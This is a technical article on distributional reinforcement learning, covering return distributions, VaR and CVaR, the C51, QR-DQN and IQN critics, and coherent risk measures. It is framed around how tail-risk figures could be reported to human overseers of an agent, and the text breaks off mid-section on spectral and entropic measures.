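# Using learned return distributions to tell human overseers about tail risk

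## What a return distribution says that an average does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action using a rule called its policy, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. It isn't told which action was correct and learns only from rewards, which may arrive long after the actions that earned them. Most methods predict the average total reward that will follow from an action. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the agent to predict the whole spread of possible totals, including the rare, very low ones, whose probability and size are the tail risk. One possible use of this prediction is to show it to an overseer, a person who decides whether the agent may act, must stop or should give up control.

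Since rewards arrive over time, the agent needs a way to add them up. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook with drones as its running example, describes a drone that serves a crowd of phone users from the air while its battery runs low. Staying put earns the most at the next step and may end the mission. Flying off to recharge earns less now and perhaps more later. The return puts both choices on one scale:

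$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $R_1$ is the next reward, $R_2$ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.5$, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 make a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25.

The same action in the same state can lead to different returns, because the rewards, the next states and the policy's choices may all involve chance. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return if the agent takes a given action and then follows a fixed policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts the mean of this distribution. Mathematicians had studied the full distribution since the 1970s, mostly for special purposes. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that it deserved a central place and trained a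 game-playing agent to predict it. The standard textbook is now *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023).

### Two actions with the same average

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. Action A always returns 10. Action B returns 12 with probability 98% and −88 with probability 2%. B's average is 0.98 × 12 + 0.02 × (−88) = 10, so anyone who sees only averages has no reason to prefer either. If B's usual return rises from 12 to 13, its average becomes 10.98 and B looks better than A, even though it still has a 2% chance of losing 88.

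Bista gives a less tidy example, with eight runs of each action. A drone that hovers gets returns between 8 and 12, with a mean of 10. A drone that moves towards its high-priority users averages 10.5, but one of its runs has a return of −10. An agent that maximises the mean will therefore move, while one that compares the low ends of the two distributions will hover.

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is zero for A and 196 for B, but it doesn't distinguish rare losses from rare gains. An action that returns 8 with probability 98% and 108 with probability 2% also has a mean of 10 and a variance of 196, yet its rare outcome is a large gain. A measure of tail risk therefore has to use only the low end of the distribution.

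The building block for such figures is the quantile. For a random return $Z$ and a share $\alpha$, the quantile is the smallest return with at least that share of outcomes at or below it:

$$q_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

Value at risk (VaR) is the quantile at a chosen low level, often 5% or 1%. Banks flip the sign to report it as a loss, but this is unnecessary for returns, where higher is better.

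B's loss takes up only the lowest 2% of outcomes, so its 5% VaR, the 5% quantile, is 12, compared with 10 for A. By this measure, B looks safer. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, trace the fault to what VaR measures, which is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases. The size of any loss beyond that point doesn't affect VaR, so B's would still be 12 if the −88 were −8,800.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the returns over the whole of the worst share:

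$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du$$

The worst 5% of B's outcomes are the 2% at −88 and another 3% at 12, so B's CVaR at 5% is (0.02 × −88 + 0.03 × 12) / 0.05 = −28. A's is 10. Banks call the same quantity expected shortfall, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proved that the two separately proposed definitions agree. CVaR also satisfies a set of consistency axioms, one of which VaR breaks.

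*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) uses a shortcut formula that is common in the literature, which takes the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. This gives the right answer for a smooth distribution. It is badly wrong for B, where every outcome is at or below 12, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives 10. The same error could happen in practice, because some agents store their predicted distribution as probabilities on a fixed grid of returns, which makes it lumpy like B.

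The chosen share matters as well as the formula. These are B's figures at several levels; every entry for A would be 10.

| Worst share of outcomes | VaR of B | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −88 | −88 |
| 5% | 12 | −28 |
| 10% | 12 | −8 |
| 50% | 12 | 8 |
| 100% | 12 | 10 |

VaR jumps by 100 points as the level passes 2%. CVaR changes gradually, but it also makes the loss look milder as the level rises, because it averages in more ordinary outcomes.

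Even when computed with the right formula at a sensible level, CVaR doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. B's 5% CVaR is −28, but B can never return −28, which is an average of outcomes at −88 and 12. Suppose action C returns 12 with probability 95% and −28 with probability 5%. C has the same mean as B, 10, and the same 5% CVaR, but its worst outcome is −28 rather than −88. An overseer who could accept a loss of 28 but not one of 88 would need to see the curve to tell the two actions apart.

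### Chance in the world and gaps in the data

So far the probabilities have been known. A real agent has to estimate them, and its learned return distribution may differ from the true one. The agent faces two kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric, which comes from chance in the world, and epistemic, which comes from its own lack of data. More data reduces only the epistemic kind. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) gives a driving example of each. A car that approaches a junction with a blocked view faces aleatoric uncertainty about whether another vehicle will pull out. A driving agent that trained only on normal traffic and then meets a speeding driver faces epistemic uncertainty.

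A return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues state that it captures the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. That epistemic uncertainty has to be represented separately. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from a range of environments that could be the real one. Each implies a single average return, and the spread of those averages is the epistemic uncertainty. In *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) show both kinds in one figure, which overlays a true return distribution and an estimated one. The width of the true curve reflects randomness in the environment, while the gap between a true quantile and its estimate is error from limited data.

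An agent that has tried action B 100 times has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of never having seen the loss. Its data then contain only 12s, and an accurate summary of them is a single spike at 12, with no spread and a 5% CVaR of 12. An overseer shown this distribution would see B as better than A on every measure, with no sign of the possible loss.

An overseer who sees a wide return distribution cannot tell from the curve alone whether the action is risky or the agent has not learned enough about it. According to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), distributional reinforcement learning offers no natural way to separate aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the outcomes) from epistemic uncertainty (the agent's lack of knowledge), but the variance of the learned distribution converges to something like the aleatoric part. Prasad, drawing on earlier work, warns that the spread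 of a trained network's quantiles mixes both. The two claims are compatible if the variance converges only at the end of training and networks in use have stopped short of that point.

A common remedy is to train several networks and compare them. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of power grids, computes two indices this way. The aleatoric index is the average variance within each network's predicted distribution. The epistemic index measures how much the networks differ, as the average squared gap between each network's quantiles and the group's mean quantiles. Suppose one network has learned B correctly and another has learned only the spike at 12. The aleatoric index is then 98 and the epistemic index is 50. If both networks missed the loss, both indices are zero, so comparing networks cannot reveal a loss that never appeared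 in their training.

### What an overseer might see, and what for

The overseer could get the whole curve, a single CVaR figure, or an alarm that sounds when the figure drops below a threshold. Researchers already plot learned return distributions to explain what an agent is doing, compute CVaR from them to choose cautious actions, and monitor them as safety signals in automated driving, as Prasad records. Bista cautions that such predictions can expose a risk but do not enforce any limit on it, so a person or another system has to act on them.

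An overseer who approves actions in advance has time to study the curve, which distinguishes B from C. Halting an agent mid-task requires a quicker check, such as an alarm that sounds when the 5% CVaR falls below zero. That alarm would stop B and let A through. Both would pass if the same threshold were applied to the average or the 5% VaR. Both would also pass if the alarm were set at −10 on the 10% CVaR, because B's 10% CVaR is −8. Whoever chooses the level and threshold therefore makes much of the decision in advance.

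Hoel and colleagues built an automatic version of the takeover. Their driving agent follows its own policy only while the variance of its predicted returns and the variance of the average return across several networks both stay below set limits. If either exceeds its limit, a backup policy takes over. A human driver could replace the backup policy. But variance is a questionable trigger for tail risk, because a rare, very high return would set it off as readily as a rare, very low one.

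The return distribution also has a limitation when an overseer is deciding whether to halt the agent or take over, because it assumes that the agent's policy stays in control. Once a person intervenes, the prediction no longer applies. A CVaR of −28 is the average return in the worst cases if the agent carries on. It does not cover what could happen if the overseer stops a car on a motorway or hands it to a driver who was looking elsewhere. A sound decision compares the tail risk of letting the agent continue with the tail risk of intervening, and the agent reports only the first.

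### Four conditions for a useful report

For a report of this kind to help an overseer, four things have to be true at once.

1. The figure summarises the right thing. B's 5% VaR of 12 is correct to the last digit and worthless as a warning.
2. The tail can be learned in principle, with the data and the learning rule at hand. Rare events leave few samples. Some learning rules also settle on a distribution that differs from the true one.
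3. The agent has learned the tail in fact. A network will output a well-formed distribution whether it has or not. When Prasad checked trained game-playing agents against simulated outcomes, the simulations contradicted many of the largest differences in risk that the agents had predicted between two actions. In a simple test corridor with known gambles, the same kind of agent got the risks right. Good results in one setting are therefore weak evidence about another.
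4. People read the report well. An overseer who takes −28 for B's worst case is off by 60 points. Alarms are hard to judge from experience, too: a perfectly accurate alarm about B will precede a normal outcome 49 times out of 50, and to the person on duty each of those looks like a false alarm.

A proof that enough data would reveal the tail is not evidence that a particular network has learned it, and an accurate CVaR does not help an overseer who has learned to ignore it.

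### Harms that the reward leaves out

All four conditions can hold and a serious harm can still go unreported, because a return includes only what the reward function scores. Bista sketches a reward for the drone network that adds points for good service and subtracts penalties for energy use, collisions and broken safety rules, each with a weight the designer picks. If the designer left out the collision penalty, a drone could clip a bystander and fly on without losing any reward, and even a perfectly accurate return distribution would not show the injury. If the penalty were included but too small, the injury would fall among the ordinary outcomes in the middle of the distribution, and no tail figure would reflect it.

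Discounting has a similar effect on harms that arrive late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 88 counts as about 32 in today's return if it comes 100 steps from now, and about 12 if it comes 200 steps from now.

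## How agents learn a return distribution

An agent can learn a return distribution by starting in the same state many times, running to the end and recording each return. Each run is called a rollout, and the share of rollouts that end badly directly estimates the risk. But rollouts are slow, and outside a simulator an agent seldom revisits exactly the same state. Most agents therefore use bootstrapping. After each step, they update their prediction towards the reward just received plus their own discounted prediction for the next state. In their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto describe this as learning "a guess from a guess". The part of the agent that makes these predictions is called the critic.

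### The distributional Bellman equation

Bootstrapping rests on an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957. In its ordinary form, the average return from a state equals the average reward for the next step plus the discounted average return from the state that follows. The distributional form leaves out the averages. If $Z(x,a)$ is the random return after action $a$ in state $x$, then

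$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma Z(X',A')$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $X'$ is the next state and $A'$ is the action the policy picks there. All three can be random. The $D$ above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution, so every possible return has the same probability on both sides.

Suppose a step earns a reward of 2 and then leads, with equal probability, to one of two states. In one, the return is always 10. In the other, the agent takes action B, which usually returns 12 but has a 2% chance of −88. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the starting point is 11 with probability 50%, 12.8 with probability 49% and −77.2 with probability 1%. The large loss is almost as big as it is in the state where the agent takes B, but half as likely. A danger several chance events ahead can therefore have a very small probability in the current distribution.

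Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, a critic that starts with wrong distributions everywhere will converge to the true ones if it repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. They measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. The order-1 version averages the gaps between quantiles, and the order-infinity version takes the largest gap.

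The proof bounds the error after one round of updating. Adding the same reward to two distributions shifts both equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Discounting multiplies the gap by $\gamma$. Mixing over the possible next states cannot produce a gap larger than the largest gap among those states. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, a property called contraction. An error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$, and within 459 rounds when $\gamma = 0.99$.

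The same argument shows that the equation has only one solution. If two different sets of distributions both satisfied it, a round of updating would leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. The solution is called the fixed point of the update because updating leaves it unchanged.

This result depends on the choice of distance. Total variation, for example, measures how much probability two distributions place on different returns. Two spikes at 5 and 6 don't overlap, either before or after the same shift and discount, so by this measure the error never shrinks.

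Convergence of the predicted distribution also depends on the policy staying fixed. During training the policy keeps changing, because the agent switches to whichever action has the highest predicted mean. Bellemare and colleagues showed that the means still converge but the distributions may not. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a coin flip between 1 and −1. Both average 0, and under one tie-breaking rule the predicted distribution alternates forever between the two. An overseer would see the worst predicted return switch between 0 and −1 while the average stayed at 0. The example is contrived, and they left open whether the problem arises in practice.

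### C51: probabilities on a fixed grid

A return distribution can have any shape, and no finite list of numbers can describe every shape exactly, so each method uses an approximation. The three standard methods all modify DQN, a neural network from 2015 that learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen and outputs one predicted mean return for each action.

C51, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017, is named after its 51 possible returns. They run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4, and for each action the network outputs a probability for every one of them. A training step works as follows:

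1. The agent acts, receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new state.
2. The algorithm finds the action in the new state with the highest predicted mean and takes that action's distribution.
3. It moves each return $z$ on the grid to $r + \gamma z$.
4. Most of the moved returns land between grid points, so it splits the probability of each between the two neighbours, giving more to the nearer one. Anything beyond the ends of the grid goes to the end point.
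5. It adjusts the network so that the prediction for the original state and action moves closer to this target, using cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification.

With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a grid return of 2 becomes 2.98. This falls between the grid points 2.8 and 3.2, so 55% of its probability goes to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2. The split keeps the mean at 2.98 but adds uncertainty to an outcome that was certain.

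Because this splitting is repeated at every step, the learned curve becomes too wide. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) reports that C51 keeps the mean right but overestimates the variance. Bellemare and colleagues noticed that their agent's predictions often looked like bell curves even though the Atari emulator is deterministic, and they suspected that the combination of grid and discounting was the cause. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proves that a version of the training rule that learns from samples still converges.

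For tail risk, the ends of the grid are a bigger problem than the splitting. A return of −88 counts as −10, and so would a return of −8,800. Bellemare and colleagues saw the limited range as a possible advantage because it lets the designer treat all extreme returns as equivalent, but an overseer who wants to know about extreme returns needs to tell them apart. The designer can widen the grid, but has to guess the worst possible return in advance, and the same number of points then gives a coarser grid, with 51 points from −100 to 100 being 4 apart.

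### QR-DQN: equally weighted quantiles

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced QR-DQN, which learns the returns themselves instead of learning probabilities for a fixed set of returns, as C51 does. The network outputs $N$ returns for each action, and each one stands for an equal share, $1/N$, of the outcomes. The designer doesn't need to set a range for the returns.

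Each estimate aims for the middle of its share, so estimate number $i$ is the quantile at level

$$\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}$$

Quantile regression, a method from economics, can learn a quantile of the return distribution from one sample at a time. To find the 5% quantile, the agent starts with any guess. It raises the guess by 0.05 of a step whenever a sampled return is at or above the guess, and lowers it by 0.95 of a step whenever a sample is below. The increases are smaller but more frequent, and they balance the decreases when 5% of samples are below the guess.

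Quantile temporal-difference learning combines this rule with bootstrapping. In place of sampled returns it uses $N$ targets, which it builds from the reward and the $N$ estimates for the next state. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, write the update for a state $x$ as

$$\theta_i(x) \leftarrow \theta_i(x) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\tau_i - \mathbb{1}\{r + \gamma\theta_j(x') < \theta_i(x)\}\Big)$$

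Here $\theta_i(x)$ is the estimate at level $\tau_i$, $x'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 if false. Each estimate moves by $\alpha$ times the difference between its level and the share of targets below the estimate.

In this example, an agent estimates four quantiles, receives a reward of 2, and uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.8. Its estimates for the current state are 0, 5, 9 and 10. Its estimates for the next state are −20, 0, 10 and 20, so the targets are −16, 2, 11 and 20.

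| Level | Old estimate | Share of targets below it | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 × (0.125 − 0.25) = −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.375 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.8 × (0.375 − 0.50) = −0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.625 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.8 × (0.625 − 0.50) = +0.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.875 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.8 × (0.875 − 0.50) = +0.3 | 10.3 |

The update depends on how many targets are below an estimate, not on how far below they are. If the lowest estimate for the next state were −2,000 instead of −20, the lowest target would be −1,798, but every number in the table would stay the same. The size of the loss affects only how long the estimate keeps falling. If the same step repeated with the same targets, the lowest estimate would take about 160 updates to fall from 0 to −16 and nearly 18,000 to fall to −1,798.

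Dabney and colleagues proved that updating the return distribution and then reducing it to $N$ quantiles is also a contraction, but in the order-infinity distance. The combined step therefore has a single fixed point, although the estimates at that point can differ from the true quantiles. Rowland and colleagues later proved that the sampled updates converge too.

For errors smaller than 1, the best-scoring version of QR-DQN uses a smoothed loss (the Huber loss) in which the size of the error also counts. A loss based entirely on squared errors would learn expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The smoothed loss blends the two, so its outputs aren't exactly quantiles. *Flow Models for Unbounded and Geometry-Aware Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Alami, Kaddah and colleagues, 2025) warns that this removes the guarantees about the learned distribution,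 and cites earlier work in which the estimates quickly collapsed to the mean. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also found, in an experiment with expectiles, that a naive learning rule shrank the whole distribution to a single point.

### IQN: a return for any level

QR-DQN learns the return at a fixed set of quantile levels, whereas the implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level as an input. Given a state and any level between 0 and 1, IQN outputs the return at that quantile for each action. It turns the level into a list of numbers and multiplies them with the features it extracts from the screen.

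At each training step, the algorithm draws random levels for the current state and for the next one, then applies the smoothed quantile loss to every pair. To choose an action, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues average the outputs at 32 random levels to approximate the mean return.

IQN makes CVaR easy to compute. Drawing the levels from 0 to 0.05 instead of from 0 to 1 gives an average over the worst 5% of the predicted distribution:

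$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta(x,a,\,0.05\,u_k), \qquad u_k \text{ uniform on } [0,1]$$

The network accepts any quantile level, however low, but training rarely samples very low ones. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues found that eight random levels per update were enough for most of the improvement in long-term scores. With eight draws, about 92% of updates contain no level below 1%. The network will still output a number if a person asks for the 0.01% quantile, but that number probably depends more on what the network learned at higher levels than on any rare loss in the data.

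### Reading VaR and CVaR off the critic

With C51, VaR is the grid return at which the probabilities, added up from the lowest return, first reach the chosen level. CVaR is the probability-weighted average of the grid returns up to and including VaR, counting only as much of the last return's probability as is needed to reach that level.

QR-DQN represents the return distribution with $N$ quantile estimates, each with probability $1/N$. With 200 quantiles, the 5% CVaR is the average of the ten lowest estimates, and the 5% VaR is the tenth lowest. With 51 quantiles, the worst 5% covers the two lowest estimates and 55% of the third, and the CVaR at any level below 1/51, or about 2%, equals the lowest estimate.

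With the basic method, the network can predict a higher return at the 1% level than at the 5% level, a fault called quantile crossing. Sorting the estimates before using them is a sensible precaution. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists later variants that enforce the right order.

The lowest level that a critic with $N$ quantiles learns is $1/(2N)$, which is about 1% for 51 quantiles and 0.25% for 200. A loss rarer than this can be missing from the output even after perfect training. The table compares critics that have learned their approximations without error, for action B and for two versions of it with a rarer loss. In each case, the usual return is 12 and the loss is −88.

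| Probability of the loss | True 5% CVaR | C51, grid from −10 to 10 | 51 quantiles | 200 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −28 | 2 | −27.2 | −28 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.2% | 8 | 9.2 | 12 | 12 |

For B itself, both quantile critics are close to the true 5% CVaR. C51 gives 2, so an alarm set to sound when the 5% CVaR falls below zero would not go off. In the last row, both quantile critics give 12, which makes the action look safer than one that always returns 10. If the loss in that row were 88,000, the true CVaR would be about −3,500, but all three critics would give the same figures as before.

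More quantiles or a wider grid would fix these particular cases. Alami and colleagues instead have the network learn a smooth curve and set its range separately for each state and action, so the designer doesn't have to guess the worst return. Any of these changes lets a critic represent a rare loss, but the critic still has to learn about that loss from data.

### Why researchers adopted these methods

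Some early work on learning return distributions was about risk. In *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012, first presented in 2010), Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues pointed out that risk managers sometimes prefer VaR or expected shortfall to the average. They extended Bellman's equation to the probability density of the return and fitted simple curves such as the Gaussian. A companion paper, *Nonparametric return distribution approximation for RL*, represented the distribution with a set of particles and used CVaR as its example.

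A simple curve can also understate the tail risk. A Gaussian with B's mean and variance has a 5% CVaR of about −19, compared with the true value of −28.

The methods of 2017 and 2018 spread because they raised scores. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues report median scores across 57 Atari games, as a percentage of a human player's score, of 79% for DQN, 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. Quantile methods are now a standard approach, according to *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and researchers have used them to steer stratospheric balloons and control robot arms.

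All the agents behind these median Atari scores, including C51, chose the action with the highest predicted mean. If someone replaced every learned distribution with a single spike at its mean, the trained agent would choose the same actions and get the same score. The scores therefore aren't evidence that the predicted tails are right. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still presents C51's good results as evidence that the distributional view is important, which may be true for learning to play well.

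To investigate why the scores rose, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared pairs of learners that received the same experience, one predicting means and the other distributions. They proved that if each learner stores a separate prediction for every state, several common C51-style updates give both the same means at every step, so the two act identically. They proved a similar result for some simple linear models.

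Lyle and colleagues compared C51 with a mean-only agent on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum. The mean-only agent learned faster with linear models, but C51 generally did better with neural networks. They concluded that C51's benefit came mainly from better learning in the early layers of the network and from the function C51 uses to turn its outputs into probabilities.

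*Stop Regressing* (2024) tested HL-Gauss, a method that trains with the same kind of classification loss as C51 but predicts only the mean return. HL-Gauss spreads a single target number into a small bell curve over a grid and trains the network to match that curve. It scored higher than C51 across 60 Atari games. Part of the width of its output comes from a smoothing setting that the designer chose, so an overseer would be wrong to read the output as a forecast of risk, even though it looks like a return distribution.

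*Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) replaced C51's combination of two losses with a single loss that has theoretical guarantees, and concluded that a better-behaved loss alone could not explain C51's performance.

There is also evidence that learning the distribution helps to estimate the mean. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared quantile learning with ordinary mean learning in nine small environments, without neural networks. After 1,000 updates, the average of 128 learned quantiles was closer to the true mean than the ordinary estimate in environments with random transitions or heavy-tailed rewards. Ordinary learning was far better in environments with no randomness. These results don't contradict the proofs by Lyle and colleagues, which cover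 C51-style updates that preserve the mean exactly, because quantile updates don't preserve it exactly.

Part of the advantage comes from limiting the size of each quantile update, which keeps one extreme reward from distorting the estimate. As the four-quantile example shows, the same limit slows the learning of a rare, very large loss. Rowland and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the limited updates but didn't learn the quantiles of the full return, and it generally did worse. Learning the return distribution therefore seems to help in itself, although the experiment measured errors in the mean, not in the tail.

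A designer who chooses a method by its score may pick a less faithful one. The smoothed loss in QR-DQN produces outputs that are not quite quantiles, but in Dabney and colleagues' original tests, the version using it had a median score of 211%, compared with 199% for the version with the exact quantile loss.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues also trained some IQN agents to act on the tail, in six Atari games. Agents that maximised CVaR instead of the mean did better in two games, Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious setting did worse in two others. These results were average scores too, so they don't show whether the lowest scores improved. The gains may have come from cautious agents staying alive longer, which earns more points in many games. It is also unclear what such an agent optimises over many steps. Lim and Malik (2022) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive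 Policies* that picking actions this way can fail to optimise either of the two standard forms of long-run CVaR.

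## Theory: which figure should stand for the downside

A critic that has learned a return distribution can supply a VaR, a CVaR or many other figures, so someone has to choose which of them the overseer sees. Financial mathematicians worked on the same choice in the 1990s. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four.

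### The four axioms

Most of this literature deals in losses, where a higher figure is worse. For returns the signs flip. Let $\rho(Z)$ be the risk figure for a random return $Z$, with a lower figure meaning more risk. The axioms are then:

- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ for any fixed amount $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(kZ) = k\rho(Z)$ for any $k \ge 0$.
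- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \ge \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. The name fits losses, for which the inequality points the other way.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain the axioms with a fictional Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to convince the agency that the owner can cover the possible costs. The size of the deposit is the risk figure. If one car costs less to run than another in both sun and rain, the agency can't demand a larger deposit for it. Adding a known fee of $5 raises the deposit by exactly $5. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the figure by 100. Two robots together never need more than the sum of their deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

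For someone reading a risk report, monotonicity means that an action never gets a worse figure than another if it always turns out at least as well. Translation invariance puts the figure on the same scale as the returns, so a guaranteed bonus of 28 would raise a CVaR of −28 to zero. Homogeneity means that changing the units of the returns rescales the figure by the same factor. Subadditivity lets the reader add up separate figures to get a limit on how bad the combined figure can be. If ten agents each have a figure of −80, the figure for all ten together is no worse than −800, however their failures are linked.

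### VaR and the sum of two bets

VaR satisfies the first three axioms and breaks the fourth. Suppose two independent bets each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise return 0. Each bet has a 5% VaR of 0 because its chance of losing is below 5%. The chance that at least one bet loses is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the pair has a 5% VaR of −100.

| | 5% VaR | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
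| One bet | 0 | −80 |
| Sum of the two separate figures | 0 | −160 |
| Both bets together | −100 | −103.2 |

CVaR passes here, since −103.2 is better than −160. If the two bets always lost together, their joint CVaR would be exactly −160.

An overseer in charge of 50 agents, each with one such bet, would see 50 reports with a VaR of 0, even though there is an 87% chance that at least one agent loses 100. The shortcut formula for CVaR, which averages every return at or below the VaR, has the same defect. It gives −4 for each bet and about −102 for the pair. Acerbi and Tasche showed this with two bonds that never default at the same time.

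VaR respects diversification if returns are jointly Gaussian and the level is 50% or lower, as Föllmer and Weber (2015) note in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*. The choice of figure hardly matters in that setting. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that for normally distributed returns, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same portfolio if a required average return is the binding constraint. The figures differ when losses are rare and lumpy, which is the case an overseer most needs to know about.

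VaR also has advantages. Like the median, it is statistically robust, meaning that a small change to the distribution usually moves it little, even if the change adds an enormous loss. Föllmer and Weber point out that CVaR lacks this robustness because it is designed to react to the tail. If the far tail of a learned distribution is mostly noise, the CVaR shown to the overseer will reflect that noise. VaR is also easier to check against what happened.

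### CVaR as an optimisation and as a worst case

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that doesn't require knowing the VaR first. Rewritten for returns, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{s}\Big\{ s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s - Z)^+\big] \Big\}$$

Here $s$ is a trial threshold, and $(s - Z)^+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of it, or zero if it doesn't. Action B returns 12 with probability 98% and −88 with probability 2%. At the 5% level, a threshold of 0 gives 0 − 20 × 0.02 × 88 = −35.2, and a threshold of 20 gives −180. The best threshold is 12, which gives 12 − 20 × 0.02 × 100 = −28, the CVaR. The best threshold is also the VaR, so one calculation produces both.

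Investors value the formula because it turns the search for a low-risk portfolio into a problem that standard software can solve. It is also useful in a risk report because any wrong threshold gives a result below the true maximum, so an error in locating the VaR can only make the action look worse than it is. The shortcut formula, which gave 10 for B, errs in the other direction. Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved their result for smooth distributions, and their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended CVaR to lumpy ones, including those built from finite samples.

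The dual form gives CVaR a different meaning. Imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but may not multiply any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. CVaR is the lowest average return that the adversary can bring about:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{Q}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[Z] \;:\; Q(\omega) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha} P(\omega) \text{ for every outcome } \omega \Big\}$$

At the 5% level, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 20. For B, it raises the chance of the loss from 2% to 40%, and the average return becomes 0.4 × (−88) + 0.6 × 12 = −28. So B's CVaR is also the average return B would have if the loss were 20 times as likely as the agent estimates. Every coherent risk measure is the worst average over some set of probability distributions, and the measures differ only in the set.

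On this reading, CVaR gives some protection against an agent's mistakes about probability, but only as a lower bound on the true average. Suppose the agent believes that B's loss has a probability of 0.5%, but the true probability is 2%. It reports a 5% CVaR of 2, which is safely below the true average of 10 but far above the true CVaR of −28. An overseer who suspects that the agent underestimates dangers by up to a factor of four should also divide the level by four and read the 1.25% CVaR, which in this example is exactly −28. A critic with only 51 quantiles is too coarse for such a level.

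The adversary can only rescale the probabilities the agent assigns, so a loss to which the agent gives zero probability does not affect the CVaR at any level.

### Spectral, entropic and mean-variance figures

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst 5% and no weight to the rest. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced a wider family, the spectral risk measures, which allow the weight to vary:

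$$\rho_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 q_u(Z)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

The weighting $\phi$ must be non-negative, integrate to 1 and never increase as outcomes get better. These conditions guarantee all four axioms. VaR violates the last condition because it puts all the weight on a single level, such as the 5% outcome, and none on worse ones, such as the 1% outcome. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) train agents on several members of the family. One mixes the mean with CVaR. Another uses exponential weights, $\phi(u) = a e^{-au}/(1 - e^{-a})$, which are largest for the worst outcomes and decrease gradually as outcomes improve.

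The entropic measure comes from exponential utility, a standard model in economics of a person who dislikes risk:

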